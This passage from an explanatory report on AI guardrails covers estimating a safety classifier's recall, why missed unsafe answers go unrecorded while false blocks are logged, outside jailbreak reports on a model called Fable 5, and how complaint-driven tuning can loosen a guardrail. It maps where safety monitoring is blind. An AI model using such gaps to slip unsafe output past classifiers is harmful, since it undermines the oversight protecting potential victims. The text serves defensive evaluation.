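| All the others | 970,000 | 2,000 | 0 | Between 0 and about 1,450 |

Based on the first group alone, recall would be 78%. But if reviewers found no misses in 2,000 of the other answers, the rule of three would still allow for up to about 1,450 misses among all the other answers, which would reduce recall to 30%. Reviewing 20,000 of those answers without finding a miss would narrow the range to between 67% and 78%. At five minutes per answer, that review would take nearly 1,700 hours.

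### Why misses are harder to count

When a guardrail wrongly blocks an answer, the user usually sees a notice and still wants the answer, and the log records the block. OpenAI asks users to report false positives through a feedback command. These reports are incomplete, because many users give up without complaining and an agent may not report anything. But the operator still has a list of every block and can check a sample.

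When a guardrail misses an unsafe answer, there is no list of errors to review, because the guardrail records the answer as acceptable and the person who received it has no reason to complain. Any harm happens later on somebody else's systems, and the victim may never learn that a language model was involved. Even a reviewer who reads the exchange may not recognise the miss, because the same words would be acceptable from a defender or because the other parts of the project are in different accounts.

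Outside researchers find some of the failures that a guardrail misses. Anthropic has a programme that lets them report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. Their reports show what can go wrong, but we can't calculate a miss rate from them because nobody knows how many unsafe requests attackers send or how many succeed.

This imbalance can affect how a company adjusts its guardrail. Complaints about false blocks arrive every day, while most misses go unnoticed, so a team that responds only to the reports it receives will keep loosening the guardrail. The block rate will fall and users will be happier, whether or not the guardrail is catching fewer attackers. To notice a loss of recall, the team has to test every new version on known unsafe requests before release and keep paying people to read traffic that nobody has complained about.
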